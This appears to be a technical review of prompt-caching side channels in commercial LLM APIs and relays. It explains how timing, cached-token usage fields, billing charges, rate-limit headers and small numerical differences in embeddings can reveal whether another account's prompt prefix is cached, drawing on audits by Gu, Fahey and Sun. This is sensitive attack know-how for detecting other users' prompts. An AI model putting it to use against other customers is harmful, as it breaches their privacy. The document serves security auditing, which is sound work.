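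*Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026) compares loading a cached prefix from disk and from memory on an edge device, a small computer outside a data centre. With 32K tokens of context, the TTFT of a Gemma 3 model was 1,819 ms from disk and 1,264 ms from memory. The extra half second hardly mattered because the device was so slow at prefill. With 16K tokens, a hit from memory was 79 times as fast as a miss. On a fast data-centre GPU, the same half second could cancel the time saved by caching several thousand tokens.

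DeepSeek keeps its API's prefix cache on disk. When it launched the cache, DeepSeek (2024) announced that TTFT for a mostly cached prompt of 128K tokens had fallen from 13 s to 500 ms. That is a saving of about 0.1 ms per token. At the same rate, a hit on 5,000 tokens would save about half a second, but the true saving should be smaller because shorter prefixes save less per token.

Gu and colleagues tested the service soon afterwards and found no significant timing difference between hits and misses. They sent each 5,000-token prompt 25 times to prime the cache, then sent it once more and timed the response. The usage fields in the responses confirmed that the cache was working. But the timings of 250 hits and 250 misses, measured over the internet, gave p = 0.75 in a test for faster hits, and a two-sided test also found no significant difference.

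With samples of this size, p = 0.75 means that the share of hits already answered never exceeded the share of misses already answered by more than about 3 percentage points. So the audit's strict threshold of 10⁻⁸ does not explain this result.

Gu and colleagues could not determine the cause. Reading from disk could have cancelled the time saved by a hit if every read had a fixed delay. A delay proportional to length is a less likely explanation, given the launch figures. If loading nearly 128K tokens took less than 500 ms, loading 5,000 would take less than about 20 ms. Long queues could also have hidden the time saved.

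The null result dates from autumn 2024 and may not hold for DeepSeek's current models and servers. DeepSeek's documentation still describes a disk cache, and the API reports the number of hit and miss tokens, which a new test could use to sort its timings into hits and misses.

### Requests that never reach the entry

A probe misses if it goes to a machine that hasn't stored the prefix, even if the experimenter primed the cache correctly. If only a fraction s of the intended hits are real, the largest gap between the cumulative response-time curves for intended hits and misses shrinks to s times its full size. A test can then fail to detect caching even though every real hit is clearly faster than every miss.

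Gu and colleagues sent one prompt 25 times in a row to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into vectors, and read the response times that the server reported. Six responses took 32 to 39 ms, and the other 19 took 76 to 280 ms. The first fast response was to the tenth request. The service probably spread the requests over several machines with separate caches, so most of the early repeats reached a machine that had not yet seen the prompt.

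Adding machines can cause more cache misses. *CacheRoute* (2026), a paper on routing requests in large clusters, gives the average time between visits to one machine as R/λ, where R is the number of machines and λ is the rate of requests with that prefix. If a customer sends one request a minute and the service spreads them at random over ten machines, each machine receives the prefix about every ten minutes. If machines discard entries after five idle minutes, most of the requests miss. Sending all requests with the same prefix to one machine avoids these misses, but then the slowest responses depend on the load on the busiest machine.

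Sun and colleagues point out that a relay may also retry a request or fall back to a different route, which may lead to a different cache.

### What timing on the server removes

Some APIs report how long the server took to handle a request. Gu and colleagues found such times for more than half of the APIs they audited, often in undocumented HTTP headers. These times exclude network delay, so comparing them with the client's own measurements shows how much time the network adds.

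The table below covers the tests in which one user sent a prompt and then a second prompt that shared the first 95% of it. Each gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between the groups' cumulative curves, calculated from the p-value for 250 timings per group.

| API | Priming requests | p, client | p, server | Gap, client | Gap, server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 9.5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁹ | 48 | 58 |
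| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻³³ | 36 | 53 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | 25 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 32 | 36 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 29 | 29 |

The p-values make timing on the server look more beneficial than it is. For GPT-4o mini, the p-value fell by a factor of more than a trillion, but the gap grew by only 10 points. The audit reports average precision for the widest cache sharing it found at each service. This measure rose from 0.79 to 0.86 for GPT-4o mini and changed by at most 0.02 for the other three APIs.

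At Lepton, timing on the server made no difference, probably because most of the intended hits were really misses. When Gu and colleagues sent identical prompts there and primed each one 25 times, the gap was about 98 points with either timing method. Hits were therefore easy to recognise, and the smaller gap after five priming requests suggests that many probes reached machines without the cached entry.

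Server-side times did not reveal caching at any API where client-side times had failed to. DeepSeek's API reported no server-side times, so they could not help explain the null result there. APIs that do report them often don't document when the server starts timing, and the reported time may or may not include time spent in the queue.

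## What do the cached-token counts in a response show?

Most large services report in each response how many input tokens they read from the cache. Network delay and queueing cannot alter this number, so one response can reveal a cache hit that might otherwise take hundreds of timing measurements to detect. If a long random prompt gets a high count, the service has almost certainly received the same text before. A count of zero is much weaker evidence that the text is not cached, because the request may not reach a matching entry or the service may not report the hit.

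### Where each service puts the count

The cached-token count appears in the usage fields, the part of a response that lists how many tokens the request used. Services differ in what they call this count and in whether their main input-token figure includes cached tokens.

| Service | Tokens read from the cache | Does the input total include them? | Separate count of writes? | Can the count be missing? |
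|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | `input_tokens_details.cached_tokens` | Yes | Yes, `cache_write_tokens` | Normally 0 after a miss |
| Anthropic | `cache_read_input_tokens` | No | Yes, `cache_creation_input_tokens` | Normally 0 after a miss |
| Google, Gemini | `cachedContentTokenCount` | Apparently | No | Yes, on one endpoint, by a user's report |
| DeepSeek | `prompt_cache_hit_tokens` | Hits and misses add up to the input | No | Not documented |
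| xAI | `input_tokens_details.cached_tokens` | Yes | No | Normally 0 after a miss |
| Groq | `cached_tokens` | Presumably | No | Apparently |
| Amazon Bedrock, Converse API | `cacheReadInputTokens` | No | Yes, `cacheWriteInputTokens` | Some reuse never appears in it |
| Amazon Bedrock, Responses API | `input_tokens_details.cached_tokens` | Yes | Yes, `cache_write_tokens` | Normally 0 after a miss |

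Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies, uses both conventions. According to AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference*, the total excludes cached tokens in Converse, Amazon's common interface for these models, but includes them in the Responses API, which Bedrock offers for OpenAI's models. Switching interfaces can therefore change whether the total includes cached tokens.

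xAI's *Prompt Caching* follows OpenAI's format and gives an example with 125 input tokens, 98 of them from the cache. Two entries in the table are less certain. Google Cloud describes its count as the cached part of the input, which suggests that the total includes it. Groq's API is compatible with OpenAI's, and Fahey read the `cached_tokens` field there, so the total should work as it does at OpenAI.

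An interface may fail to pass on the cached-token count, so a missing field doesn't necessarily mean the count was zero. In *Question with "Usage" in OpenAI compatibility*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of Gemini's OpenAI-compatible endpoint got totals for input and output but no cached-token field. The prompt had only 758 tokens, and the minimums for caching in Google's *Context caching* start at 1,024, so there was probably no cache hit to report. The thread doesn't show whether the field would have appeared after a hit.

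When Anthropic streams a response, it sends the cached-token count in the opening event, before any text. A client can also set `max_tokens` to 0, which makes Anthropic process the prompt and return the usage fields without generating an answer. Anthropic intends this for filling the cache in advance, but the usage fields also show whether the prefix was already cached. If it wasn't, the request stores it, so a second probe may hit only because of the first.

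### One response in two conventions

OpenAI gives an example of a request with 12,000 input tokens. The service read 4,000 of them from the cache, wrote 7,000 to it and processed the other 1,000 as ordinary input. Anthropic's fields would describe the same request differently:

| | OpenAI's convention | Anthropic's convention |
|---|---|---|
| `input_tokens` | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Read from the cache | 4,000 | 4,000 |
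| Written to the cache | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Whole input | 12,000 | 1,000 + 4,000 + 7,000 = 12,000 |

In both cases, a third of the input came from the cache. A program that applied OpenAI's formula to Anthropic's fields would divide 4,000 by 1,000 and get 400%. Conversely, adding up all three of OpenAI's figures would count a 12,000-token prompt as 23,000 tokens. DeepSeek's fields would show 4,000 hit tokens and 8,000 miss tokens, but not how many tokens the service had stored.

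One example in Anthropic's guide doesn't fit the guide's formula. A sample response for the one-hour cache has 2,048 input tokens, 1,800 tokens read from the cache and 248 written to it. The last two add up to 2,048, as if the input count already included them, whereas the formula would give a total of 4,096. The other examples follow the formula, so this one is probably a mistake.

Many relays translate the fields, which adds to the confusion. LiteLLM, one of the open-source relay programs that Sun and colleagues tested, converts every provider's figures to OpenAI's convention, according to its *Prompt Caching* page. An example in DigitalOcean's *How to Use Prompt Caching in Serverless Inference* uses OpenAI's older field name, `prompt_tokens`, but Anthropic's way of counting. After a hit on 1,043 tokens, `prompt_tokens` is 14 and `total_tokens` is 114, which includes 100 output tokens but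 not the cached ones. Comparing the reported total with the known length of the prompt is an easy way to tell which convention applies.

### Why a positive count on a random prompt is strong evidence

If one account sends a long random text and a second account then gets a positive cached-token count for the same text, chance is not a realistic explanation. Fahey built prompts from random letters separated by spaces, because most tokenizers treat a letter and the space before it as one token. With an alphabet of only 26 letters, the probability that another prompt begins with the same 16 letters is 26⁻¹⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻²³. For 128 letters, it is about 10⁻¹⁸¹. Even a cache with a trillion other prompts would be extremely unlikely to contain an accidental match.

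Some services report cached tokens even for text that nobody has sent before, so an experimenter has to rule out other sources of a positive count. On one route to a Grok model, Sun and colleagues sent two fresh prompts of 769 and 770 tokens and got cached-token counts of 162 and 163. Text that the service or the relay puts in front of every prompt could explain this background. An exact repeat of the first prompt raised the count to 768, so the real hit was easy to recognise, but treating any count above zero as a hit would have been wrong. At another service, the background was 128 tokens, and a shared cache entry added 832.

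The match can also come from the experimenter's own traffic. If a request times out and the client resends it, the first attempt may already have stored the prefix. A random generator with the same seed in every run has a similar effect, because it produces the same "fresh" prompts each time. Sun and colleagues allowed no retries in their main tests. They also recorded the requests that left each relay program they ran, which showed that the relay contacted the provider each time instead of returning its own stored answer.

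At OpenAI, the cached-token count is the number of tokens billed as cache reads. OpenAI warns that the lifetime of a cache entry governs this price but does not guarantee that the server reuses stored keys and values or responds faster. A count of 4,000 therefore shows that OpenAI recognised the prefix from an earlier request, which is enough for a test of cache sharing. It does not prove that the server skipped the prefill for those tokens, so a response can be slow even when the count is high.

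### Why zero is ambiguous

xAI's guide explains a count of 0 as a cache miss in which the service computed the entire prompt from scratch. This may be an accurate description of what happened to the request, but it leaves open why no entry was available. An auditor would like to conclude that the two accounts have separate caches. The same zero can appear when they share one.

A separate count of writes narrows down the possibilities:

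| Read | Written | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The service neither found nor stored a prefix. The prompt may be too short or have no breakpoint. |
| 0 | Above 0 | The prompt was eligible, but the service found no entry it could use and stored a new one. |
| Above 0 | 0 | The service found an entry and stored nothing new. |
| Above 0 | Above 0 | The service found an entry for the beginning and stored a longer prefix. |

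The first row often means that the prompt is below the minimum cacheable length. Anthropic processes such prompts normally and returns no error, even if the client has marked them for caching. The row can also mean that the model doesn't support caching. Groq's *Prompt caching* lists the few Groq models that do.

An auditor would expect the second row if the two accounts were isolated, but it can also have other causes. The probe may have reached a server that doesn't hold the entry, or arrived after the entry expired or before it was available. DeepSeek takes several seconds to build an entry.

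#### A shared beginning that the service does not look up

Sometimes the entry exists and has not expired, but the service cannot use it because the two prompts diverge in the wrong place. DeepSeek's *Context Caching* gives an example with three requests that share a long beginning, A, and have different endings:

1. The first request, A + B, stores a prefix that ends after B.
2. The second request, A + C, misses because it doesn't contain the whole stored prefix. The service notices that both requests begin with A and stores A separately.
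3. The third request, A + D, hits on A.

An experimenter who stopped after the second request would see zero cached tokens, even if both requests came from the same account. For long inputs, DeepSeek also stores prefixes at fixed intervals, so the second request may still get a partial hit.

Clients of OpenAI's newer models can lose cache hits in similar ways. From GPT-5.6 onwards, the service looks for stored prefixes only at certain places in the prompt, such as the ends of messages. If the client sends a message and later sends a longer version of it, the old endpoint is now in the middle of a message, where the service doesn't check. A client can also lose a hit by changing the caching mode. If the first request lets OpenAI place the breakpoint and the second allows only breakpoints set by the client, the second request ignores the stored prefix unless the client has put a breakpoint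 in exactly the same place.

#### Reuse that the count leaves out

Because of billing rules, the cached-token count can leave out an entry that the service found. For example, if an OpenAI client stores a 2,000-token prefix for 30 minutes and then requests a 12-hour entry for 5,000 tokens that include those 2,000, OpenAI bills all 5,000 as a new write and the cached-token count is 0. Similarly, Anthropic does not count a match on a five-minute entry as a read if a later one-hour breakpoint in the prompt misses.

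Amazon's Nova models automatically reuse repeated prompt prefixes, but AWS doesn't bill this reuse as cache reads or include it in the usage fields, so only timing could reveal a hit. One Gemini user reported in the forum post *cachedContentTokenCount only showing explicit cached tokens* that the count omitted automatic hits whenever the request also used an explicitly created cache. If this holds generally, clients have to turn off explicit caching to test for automatic caching.

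#### Relays that change accounts or fields

A relay may have several provider keys and choose a different one for each request. In a test with a pool of two keys, Sun and colleagues found that one customer read the other's cache entry in all three trials where the relay picked the same key for both, and in none of the three where it picked different keys. The customers could not see which key the relay had chosen.

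Such zeros can outnumber the hits. Sun and colleagues detected sharing in only 2 of 9 valid trials on one commercial relay's default route and 1 of 8 on another's, so a single trial on either would most likely have suggested that the accounts were isolated. They also surveyed 28 model labels on OpenRouter and classified 11 as inconclusive, mostly because they could not confirm that the prefix had entered the cache or that the requests had taken comparable routes. They reported a valid negative for only one. Distinguishing a separate cache from a failed test requires control requests, such as a repeat from the account that stored the prefix.

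### Timing and counts side by side

Fahey's *CacheProbe* tests are especially useful because they recorded both signals for the same requests. Fahey wanted to know whether OpenRouter customers could hit each other's cache entries even when the provider kept its own customers' caches separate. The tests ran from 12 November to 8 December 2025 on a cloud machine in Virginia and covered GPT-4o mini at OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b at Groq and Qwen3-8B at Fireworks. Fahey needed a one-token output limit for precise timing, which restricted the choice of models because OpenRouter did not accept that limit for some newer ones.

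Each provider went through six arrangements. There were three routes, each with the same account in both roles and then with two different accounts:

- directly to the provider
- through OpenRouter with its default credentials, which Fahey expected its customers to share
- through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider key, a mode called "bring your own key" (BYOK)

For each arrangement, Fahey collected 250 pairs of measurements. Each pair began with a new random prompt, which served as the miss. A simulated victim then sent a different random prompt to prime the cache, and the attacker's account sent a probe that matched the first 3,891 of the victim's 4,096 tokens (95%) and differed in the rest. Fahey paused half a second between requests. Alternating misses and probes exposed both groups to similar network conditions and load.

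Fahey treated caching as detected by timing if a KS test gave p below 10⁻⁸, and by token counts if more than half of the probes showed cached tokens exceeding 90% of the shared prefix, which is about 3,500 tokens. Either signal was enough for a positive result.

| Route and accounts | Provider | Mean TTFT, miss | Mean TTFT, probe | p | Timing | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, same | Groq | 0.460 s | 0.766 s | 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | yes | yes |
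| Direct, same | Fireworks | 0.445 s | 0.403 s | 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | yes | no |
| Direct, same | OpenAI | 0.825 s | 0.784 s | 0.13 | no | yes |
| Direct, different | Groq | 0.432 s | 0.292 s | 0.0083 | no | no |
| Direct, different | Fireworks | 0.374 s | 0.379 s | 0.61 | no | no |
| Direct, different | OpenAI | 0.870 s | 0.900 s | 0.69 | no | no |
| OpenRouter default, same | Groq | 0.413 s | 0.351 s | 0.0024 | no | yes |
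| OpenRouter default, same | Fireworks | 0.468 s | 0.419 s | 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ | yes | no |
| OpenRouter default, same | OpenAI | 0.940 s | 0.572 s | 0.0045 | no | yes |
| OpenRouter default, different | Groq | 0.396 s | 0.365 s | 0.0017 | no | yes |
| OpenRouter default, different | Fireworks | 0.428 s | 0.386 s | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | yes | no |
| OpenRouter default, different | OpenAI | 0.574 s | 0.858 s | 0.61 | no | yes, 4.8% of probes |
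| OpenRouter BYOK, same | Groq | 0.416 s | 0.405 s | 0.40 | no | yes |
| OpenRouter BYOK, same | Fireworks | 0.332 s | 0.281 s | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | yes | yes |
| OpenRouter BYOK, same | OpenAI | 1.77 s | 1.36 s | 0.29 | no | yes |
| OpenRouter BYOK, different | Groq | 0.429 s | 0.428 s | 0.69 | no | no |
| OpenRouter BYOK, different | Fireworks | 0.475 s | 0.513 s | 0.61 | no | no |
| OpenRouter BYOK, different | OpenAI | 1.58 s | 1.27 s | 0.16 | no | no |

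At least one signal showed caching in each of the nine arrangements with a single account. Cached-token counts showed it in seven and timing in four, but only two arrangements showed it in both. An auditor who relied on a single signal would therefore have missed some caching.

Groq's results show most clearly why the counts are useful. With direct access and one account, the probes averaged 0.766 s and the misses 0.460 s. The timing test still came out positive because a KS test responds to any difference between two distributions, even when the probes are slower than the misses. Without the counts, an experimenter might have attributed the result to something other than the cache. Fahey also reports a 100% hit rate at Groq for different accounts using OpenRouter's default credentials, although the timing test did not reach the threshold. Because the counts showed hits, the weak timing signal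 cannot be explained by requests failing to reach the cache entry.

At Fireworks, by contrast, the counts showed nothing on the default OpenRouter route, while timing showed sharing between accounts (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵). The maximum gap between the cumulative timing curves was about 36 percentage points, compared with about 34 for a single account on the same route, so another account's prefix was about as easy to detect as one's own.

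Through OpenRouter's default credentials, 12 of 250 probes (4.8%) sent to OpenAI from a different account showed a hit. Timing did not reveal these hits (p = 0.61), as expected when 95% of the intended hits are misses. OpenAI spreads requests over several machines, but that is unlikely to be the whole reason for the low rate, since more than half of the probes hit when the same account sent both the original requests and the probes. Something on the route seems to have prevented the two accounts from sharing a cache most of the time. A test with only a few requests would probably have found no sharing.

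With separate provider keys, neither signal showed sharing at any of the three providers. Sun and colleagues later repeated this comparison on one OpenRouter route using counts alone. One account read the other's entry in five of five trials with the default credentials and in none of five with separate keys. In the trials with separate keys, the account that had stored the prefix could still read it each time, so a failure to cache did not cause the other account's misses. They point out that switching to BYOK also changes the capacity, scheduling and routing of the requests. Their tests on their own relay programs are better evidence that the credential matters. With two of these programs, replacing a shared credential with two independent ones turned the hits into misses.

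Fahey's design would have to change for OpenAI's current models. On GPT-4o mini, OpenAI places breakpoints at regular intervals, so two prompts can differ at the end and still share most of an entry. On GPT-5.6 and later, the default breakpoint is at the end of the latest message, so a single-message probe whose last 5% differs from the priming prompt would get a cached-token count of zero, even if the same account sent both. The experimenter would have to put an explicit breakpoint after the shared part in both requests.

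### Where the *CacheProbe* text and table disagree

The paper's text gives p-values from 0.13 to 0.69 for direct access with different accounts, but its table lists 0.0083 for Groq, and the 0.13 belongs to OpenAI's single-account test. The low Groq value is not good evidence of sharing, because no probe in that test showed cached tokens. Across the six tests in which different accounts used separate provider credentials, the probability of at least one p-value that low by chance is about 5%. But the Groq probes were 140 ms faster on average, so timing alone could easily mislead an auditor who used a looser threshold than 10⁻⁸.

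A second disagreement concerns Fireworks. According to the text, Fireworks does not report cached tokens, but the table includes a positive result based on counts for a single account using BYOK. Either the table is wrong, or the field was available on at least one route and its absence elsewhere may have depended on the route. The finding that different accounts shared cache entries at Fireworks is based on timing, so it holds in both cases.

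The table also marks OpenAI's 4.8% as a detection, although Fahey's rule requires more than 50%. That rule is reasonable for deciding whether caching works reliably, but too strict for deciding whether two accounts ever share a cache, since even one count of more than 3,500 cached tokens on a fresh random prompt would be hard to explain any other way. The 12 hits therefore support Fahey's conclusion that some sharing occurred at OpenAI through OpenRouter.

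Fahey reports about 9,000 requests, or two for each of the 4,500 pairs. But the procedure he describes has three per pair, including the priming request, which would total 13,500. Fahey probably counted only the requests that supplied a timing.

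## Can a hit be read from the bill, the rate limit or the output?

A client that gets no cached-token count can sometimes calculate one from the charge, because services discount cached input. One hit often saves only a fraction of a cent, so a bill in whole cents may reveal hits only after several requests. Anthropic doesn't count cached tokens toward its input rate limit, so a hit uses less of the customer's allowance. For one OpenAI model, the output was slightly different on cache hits.

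### What cached input costs

OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024), the launch announcement, priced cached input at half the normal input rate. Discounts have grown since then. The table gives current prices per million tokens from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and the price lists of Anthropic, Google and Google Cloud.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Multiple | Writing or storing |
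|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 0.025 | Write at 1.25× (5 minutes) or 2× (1 hour) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 0.05 | Same |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | 0.1 | Same |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | 0.05 | Write at 1.25× (30 minutes) or 2.5× (12 hours) |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | 0.1 | Same |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | 0.1 | Storage at $0.50 per million tokens per hour |
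| A Gemini 4 model on Google Cloud | $4.00 | $0.20 | 0.05 | Write prices start on 12 January 2027 |
| DeepSeek, cheapest off-peak rate | $0.22 | $0.007 | 0.03 | None listed |

The multiple is 0.1 for most Claude models, 0.05 for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 for versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. It can also vary within a model. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2.1 has a multiple of 0.1 for text and 0.0125 for audio.

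The cache write price replaces the normal input price. At 1.25×, storing 1,000 tokens costs as much as 1,250 ordinary ones, so a miss can cost more than the same request without caching.

Google charges by the hour to store explicit caches, whether or not any request reads them. Storing 100,000 tokens for an hour costs $0.05 on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and one read of those tokens saves $0.0675. If only one request reads the cache in that hour, the net saving is about a quarter of what a client that forgot about storage would expect.

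### From a charge to a cached-token count

Suppose that a prompt has N tokens, that the service reads c of them from the cache, and that it charges p per ordinary token and r × p per cached token. Without a write charge, the input costs:

cost = p × (N − c) + r × p × c = p × (N − (1 − r) × c)

Solving for c gives:

c = (N − cost/p) / (1 − r)

In the relay tests by Sun and colleagues, cache hits at OpenAI covered 1,408 tokens. At an example price of $1 per million tokens, with cached tokens billed at a tenth of that, a 1,500-token prompt costs $0.0015 on a miss. With a 1,408-token hit, the client pays full price for only the other 92 tokens, and the total is $0.0002328. The client can also calculate the size of the hit from the charge. At full price, $0.0002328 would pay for 232.8 tokens, and (1,500 − 232.8) / 0.9 = 1,408.

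The client first has to subtract the charge for output. Output costs three to five times as much as input for every model in the table with both prices available, and Google's output price includes hidden reasoning. If output costs five times as much as input, overlooking 100 output tokens would lower the calculated c by 556 in this example.

Write charges add a second unknown. If the service also writes m tokens at w times the normal price, the cost becomes:

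cost = p × (N − (1 − r) × c + (w − 1) × m)

Many combinations of c and m now give the same charge. With r = 0.1 and w = 1.25, reading 2,000 tokens from the cache and writing 7,200 to it costs the same as processing 9,200 ordinary tokens, so the charge doesn't show that there was a hit.

The 12,000-token request in OpenAI's guide writes 7,000 tokens to the cache, 3,000 for 30 minutes and 4,000 for 12 hours. At a base price of $1 per million tokens, the request costs $0.01515, compared with $0.012 without caching. The simple formula would give a cached-token count of −3,500.

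The problem goes away if the client knows that the service either reads or writes every token, for instance because a breakpoint stands at the very end of the prompt. Then m = N − c, and if all writes have the same price:

c = (w × N − cost/p) / (w − r)

Write charges even make a hit easier to detect from the bill in this case. Each cached token saves 1.15 times the normal price instead of 0.9 times, because a miss would have incurred the write charge.

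### How precise the charge has to be

An error of e dollars in the cost changes the calculated c by e / (p × (1 − r)) tokens. The table applies this formula to a hit on 1,408 tokens at three price levels, excluding write charges.

| Price and multiple | Saving from one hit | Hits needed to save a cent | Error in c, cost to the nearest cent | Error in c, cost to the nearest millionth of a dollar |
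|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10, 0.1 (Claude Haiku 5.5) | $0.00013 | 79 | up to 55,556 tokens | up to 6 tokens |
| $1.00, 0.1 (the example above) | $0.0013 | 8 | up to 5,556 tokens | less than 1 token |
| $8.00, 0.05 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | $0.0107 | 1 | up to 658 tokens | less than 1 token |

An account balance shown in whole cents can therefore reveal a single hit on an expensive model, while dozens of hits are needed on a cheap one. This assumes that the service adds up exact charges and rounds only the total. If it rounded each charge to the nearest cent first, both $0.0015 and $0.0002328 would become zero, and sending more requests would not make the hits visible in the balance.

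To produce a one-cent difference in the bill, the experimenter needs eight different prompts, each with its own priming request, because a repeated probe may hit the prefix stored by the earlier probe.

A combined charge for several requests shows only their total cached tokens, not which requests hit the cache. If ten prompts of 1,500 tokens together show 7,040 cached tokens, five of them may have hit on 1,408 tokens each, or all ten on about half as many. Other traffic on the account makes the total harder to interpret, especially if the balance takes hours to update. Running the probes from a separate account would isolate their charges, but it could also put them outside the cache scope the experimenter wants to test.

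A service that returned the exact cost with each response would avoid both the delay and the mixing of requests. Sun and colleagues include prices among what a relay's customer can observe. A cost given to the nearest millionth of a dollar for a single response would be nearly as informative as a cached-token count. A client that calculates the cost from the token counts, as OpenAI's guide describes, learns nothing new about the cache, but an amount the service actually charged can be used to check those counts.

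### When the price itself is uncertain

The calculation fails if the client has the wrong price p. DeepSeek charges twice as much at peak times as off-peak, so a client that assumed the peak price for an off-peak miss would wrongly conclude that about half the prompt came from the cache. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. At OpenAI, the rate depends on how fast the customer wants the answer, and regional processing adds 10% for recent models.

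A wrong value of r, the cached-price multiple, causes a smaller error. DeepSeek's multiple is about 0.03, but Doubleword, another company that hosts DeepSeek's models, charges $1.32 for input to DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.13 for cached input, a multiple of 0.1. Applying DeepSeek's multiple to a Doubleword charge would give about 93% of the true cached-token count.

Relays can remove the signal from the bill by charging the full input price for a hit and keeping the discount. A flat subscription costs the same whether requests hit or miss the cache. If the plan has a usage limit, hits could still affect the usage meter, depending on how it weights cached tokens.

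### Rate limits that leave out cached tokens

Many services limit how many tokens a customer may send per minute. OpenAI counts cached tokens towards this limit in full, so a hit leaves the same remaining allowance as a miss.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a different rule, in which ordinary input and cache writes count toward the limit on input tokens per minute but cache reads do not. Anthropic introduced this exception with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a limit of 2 million tokens per minute and 80% of input read from the cache, a customer can send 10 million input tokens per minute.

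Responses carry the remaining allowance in the header `anthropic-ratelimit-input-tokens-remaining`, rounded to the nearest thousand. The allowance refills continuously up to its maximum. Between two readings, it therefore changes as follows, as long as it stays below the maximum:

remaining after = remaining before + refill − (N − c)

At a limit of 2 million tokens per minute, the allowance refills by 33,333 tokens every second. Suppose it is full and the client sends a prompt of 100,000 tokens. One second after the service deducts them, the allowance would be about 1,933,000 if the prompt missed the cache, but already full if almost the whole prompt hit. After three seconds, it would be full in both cases. The allowance recovers from a miss on 1,408 tokens in 42 ms, so the method suits only long prompts.

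Anthropic deducts an estimate from the allowance when a request starts and corrects it while the request runs, so the response headers may still reflect the estimate. It is probably safer to read the allowance from a short follow-up request.

Customers can slow the refill by setting a lower limit for one workspace. At 30,000 tokens per minute, only 500 tokens return each second, so the limit takes 33 seconds to recover from a miss on 16,384 tokens. The client might then be able to detect misses without the header, by sending two different prompts of 16,384 tokens a second apart. If both miss, they exceed the limit, and the second should fail with error 429, the code for a rate limit. If both hit, neither counts toward the limit. This test could fail if the initial estimate ignores the cache, since the service might then reject a request that would have hit.

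All this is a prediction from Anthropic's accounting rules, and an experimenter would have to calibrate it with known hits and misses. Direct customers have little need for it because the usage fields already contain the count. It might help customers of a relay that drops the usage fields but forwards the headers. But if those customers share one provider account, they also share its rate-limit allowance, and their traffic could easily hide a single hit.

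### Small numerical differences in the output

In theory, a hit doesn't change the model's results, but computers round numbers as they calculate, so doing the same calculation in a different way can produce small differences.

Gu and colleagues noticed such differences in the vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. When they sent a 5,000-token prompt repeatedly, most responses at normal speed contained exactly the same vector. The fast responses, which were probably hits, contained a slightly different vector. Each coordinate differed by about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. For one prompt, the third coordinate was −0.044506 in the normal vector and −0.044554 in the fast responses, a difference of about 0.1%.

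The paper prints the times and the first five coordinates for three prompts, each sent 25 times. The fast responses took at most 63 ms on the server, and all the others took at least 75 ms.

| Prompt | Fast responses | Of these, with the usual fast vector | Other responses | Of these, with the normal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 19 | 15 |
| Second | 7 | 7 | 18 | 14 |
| Third | 9 | 8 | 16 | 10 |

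The fast vector appeared in 21 of the 22 fast responses and in none of the 53 slower ones. In these examples, if a prompt's fast vector is known, hits can be identified almost perfectly from the returned vector. The vector might also show whether a response was a hit when its timing is unclear. One response took 63 ms, well above the usual 32 to 40 ms for a hit, but its vector matched those of the other hits.

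Every prompt has its own fast vector, and to learn it the experimenter has to produce a hit on that prompt, which means storing the prompt in the cache first. So the method can't be used to check whether somebody else has sent the prompt.

Treating any departure from the normal vector as a sign of a hit works much less well, because 14 of the 36 responses that departed from it were slow. Some of these slow responses also differed from it by more than the hits did. In the first coordinate of the first prompt's vector, for example, a response that took 216 ms differed from the normal value by 0.00012, about 13 times as much as the hits did.

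Gu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI stored the KV cache at lower numerical precision, so a hit would use rounded copies of the keys and values that a miss computes afresh. They suspect that the unusual slow responses came from other types of GPU, which can round differently. They could not check either explanation from outside. Alternatively, a hit might change how the server groups its calculations. Rounded sums can depend on the order of addition, so the result could differ even if the cache kept full precision.

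When the team changed only the end of a prompt, the timings still showed caching but the vector changed, so the vectors did not come from a store of finished answers.

Chat models offer less to compare because they return words, and a tiny numerical change rarely alters the next word. Anthropic states that responses are identical with and without caching. OpenAI states that caching does not change how the model generates its output, but that identical requests may still produce different answers. A changed answer is therefore not evidence of a hit. Some services can return the probability of each output token, which would make smaller changes visible, but differences between GPUs could also affect those probabilities.

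## How do minimum lengths and block sizes limit the signals?

Two prompts that share only a few hundred tokens rarely produce a cache hit at a commercial service, because most large services cache nothing below a minimum of 512 to 4,096 tokens. Above the minimum, the cached-token count often rises in steps, so the shared prefix can grow by a hundred tokens or more before the client sees any change.

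### Blocks, reporting steps and minimum lengths

Three lengths are easy to confuse:

- The block is the unit in which a server stores and matches prefixes. In vLLM, it has 16 tokens by default.
- The reporting step is the increment in which the cached-token count can rise.
- The minimum cacheable length is the length below which a service neither stores nor reuses a prefix.

The storage block size, the rounding of token counts and the minimum prefix length can all differ within one service. For example, a server could store blocks of 16 tokens, round its counts down to multiples of 128 and ignore prefixes shorter than 1,024 tokens.

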